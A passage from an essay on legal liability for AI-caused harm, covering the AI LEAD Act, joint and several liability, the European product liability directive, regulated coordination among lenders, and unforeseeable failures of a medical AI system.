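A deployer, meaning anyone who uses or operates the system, would generally escape liability if it used the system as the developer intended. It could be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system, according to *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill.

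Another rule applies when victims can't get compensation from the developer. If a hospital buys a triage system and the developer then goes bankrupt, an injured patient can sue the hospital for everything the developer would have owed. The hospital can seek its money back from the developer, but it may recover little.

The bill is less clear about what happens when both the developer and the hospital are at fault. It would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole. Suppose the developer caused 70% of a patient's $1 million loss and the hospital 30%, and the developer can't pay. Under the usual rule, the hospital owes $1 million, but if "portion" limits its liability, it owes only $300,000. The patient might still recover the rest under the rule for bankrupt developers,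 but a law meant to make liability predictable shouldn't leave this to be argued in court.

The bill fits the lenders' case better than the European directive does, in that it covers financial harm and defines AI broadly enough to include a simple scoring rule. A lender that wrote its own rule would be both developer and deployer. But the district would still have to show that a defect, carelessness or a broken promise was a proximate cause of its loss. Like the directive, the bill is designed for supply chains, in which several companies contribute to one product. Here, each of the 80 lenders has a complete product of its own, and the harm comes from all of these products being in use at once.

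### Duties to act together

Twenty-one lenders could have saved the district $8 million by holding back together, at a cost to themselves of about $1 million, so the natural remedy is to make the lenders cooperate.

An agreement could be fair to all the lenders. Suppose 59 lenders tighten and share their savings of $2.95 million equally with the 21 that hold back. Each of the 80 ends up $36,875 better off than if none had tightened, and nobody in the district loses anything. But competition law may forbid such a deal, and each lender would rather be one of the 59 and keep its whole $50,000.

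A regulator could solve both problems by issuing 59 permits to tighten, letting the lenders trade them, and fining any lender that tightens without one. A $60,000 fine would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. The permits would tend to go to the lenders with the most bad loans to avoid. The equivalent for AI companies under competitive pressure would be to require the same safety tests of all of them, so that a careful company no longer falls behind.

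Coordination also changes what each lender can be blamed for. With exactly 59 lenders tightening, any of the other 21 that tightened in breach of the limit would be the 60th and would cut off the district. The limit therefore removes all three excuses. That lender couldn't say that its decision made no difference, it couldn't plead ignorance because it would know the limit, and it couldn't call $8 million a small share.

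Leaving no margin would be reckless, however. If the regulator issued only 50 permits, ten lenders would have to cheat before the district lost its credit, and a lender that cheated alone could again say it had made no difference. A limit that is safer for the district therefore makes any one breach matter less. The law can deal with this by treating the breach itself as the wrong, whatever its consequences, just as the police can fine a driver for running a red light on an empty road.

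When there is no regulator with this power and no agreement, a lender that has noticed the danger can at least warn the government or a consumer group, with little effort or expense. Competition law is unlikely to prevent this. The lender can't excuse keeping quiet by saying that the others would have tightened anyway, though that may excuse its own tightening. The duty to warn applies only to lenders that had some reason to suspect a threshold, and in the original case perhaps none did.

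### Why none of this gives the developer foresight

In the clinic, one person already knows everything that any contributor knows and makes every decision, so there is nothing to merge. Suppose the developer fills all four roles in the European code by hiring people to own the risk, monitor it, audit the monitoring and oversee the others. They would see the same test results that she did, and they could not have foreseen the failure either, because no expert could have. Porter and colleagues argue more generally that having a role in an AI system is not enough for blame, because a system can behave in unexpected ways without anyone having done wrong. They were criticising a UNESCO recommendation that implies people with such a role should always be responsible for what the system does.

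Independent overseers could still help by asking whether the system's continued learning finds enough extra tumours to justify the risk, and by insisting that the developer freeze the system if not. This would improve a decision the developer already controlled, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which tumours the system was about to miss.

Adding defendants doesn't solve the problem of unforeseeable harm either. Suppose a court awards the patient's family $2 million and the developer has only $500,000. If the clinic is also liable, joint and several liability lets the family collect the remaining $1.5 million from it. But the court must first find both of them liable, and under negligence law both can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

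Under the new European directive, the developer couldn't defend herself by saying that the defect arose only after the system went into use, because she still controlled its software. But she would escape liability if she proved that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. The same proof would protect any other company the family sued under the directive. Member states may keep existing laws that rule out this defence, or rule it out for particular kinds of product, so whether the family is paid may depend on where the patient died.

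Pooling information among clinics might do more. If 50 clinics ran similar systems and reported every missed tumour to one office, that office might notice, after three or four cases, a pattern that no single clinic could have seen. The developer would then have a warning, but too late for the patients in those first cases, whose deaths nobody could have foreseen.
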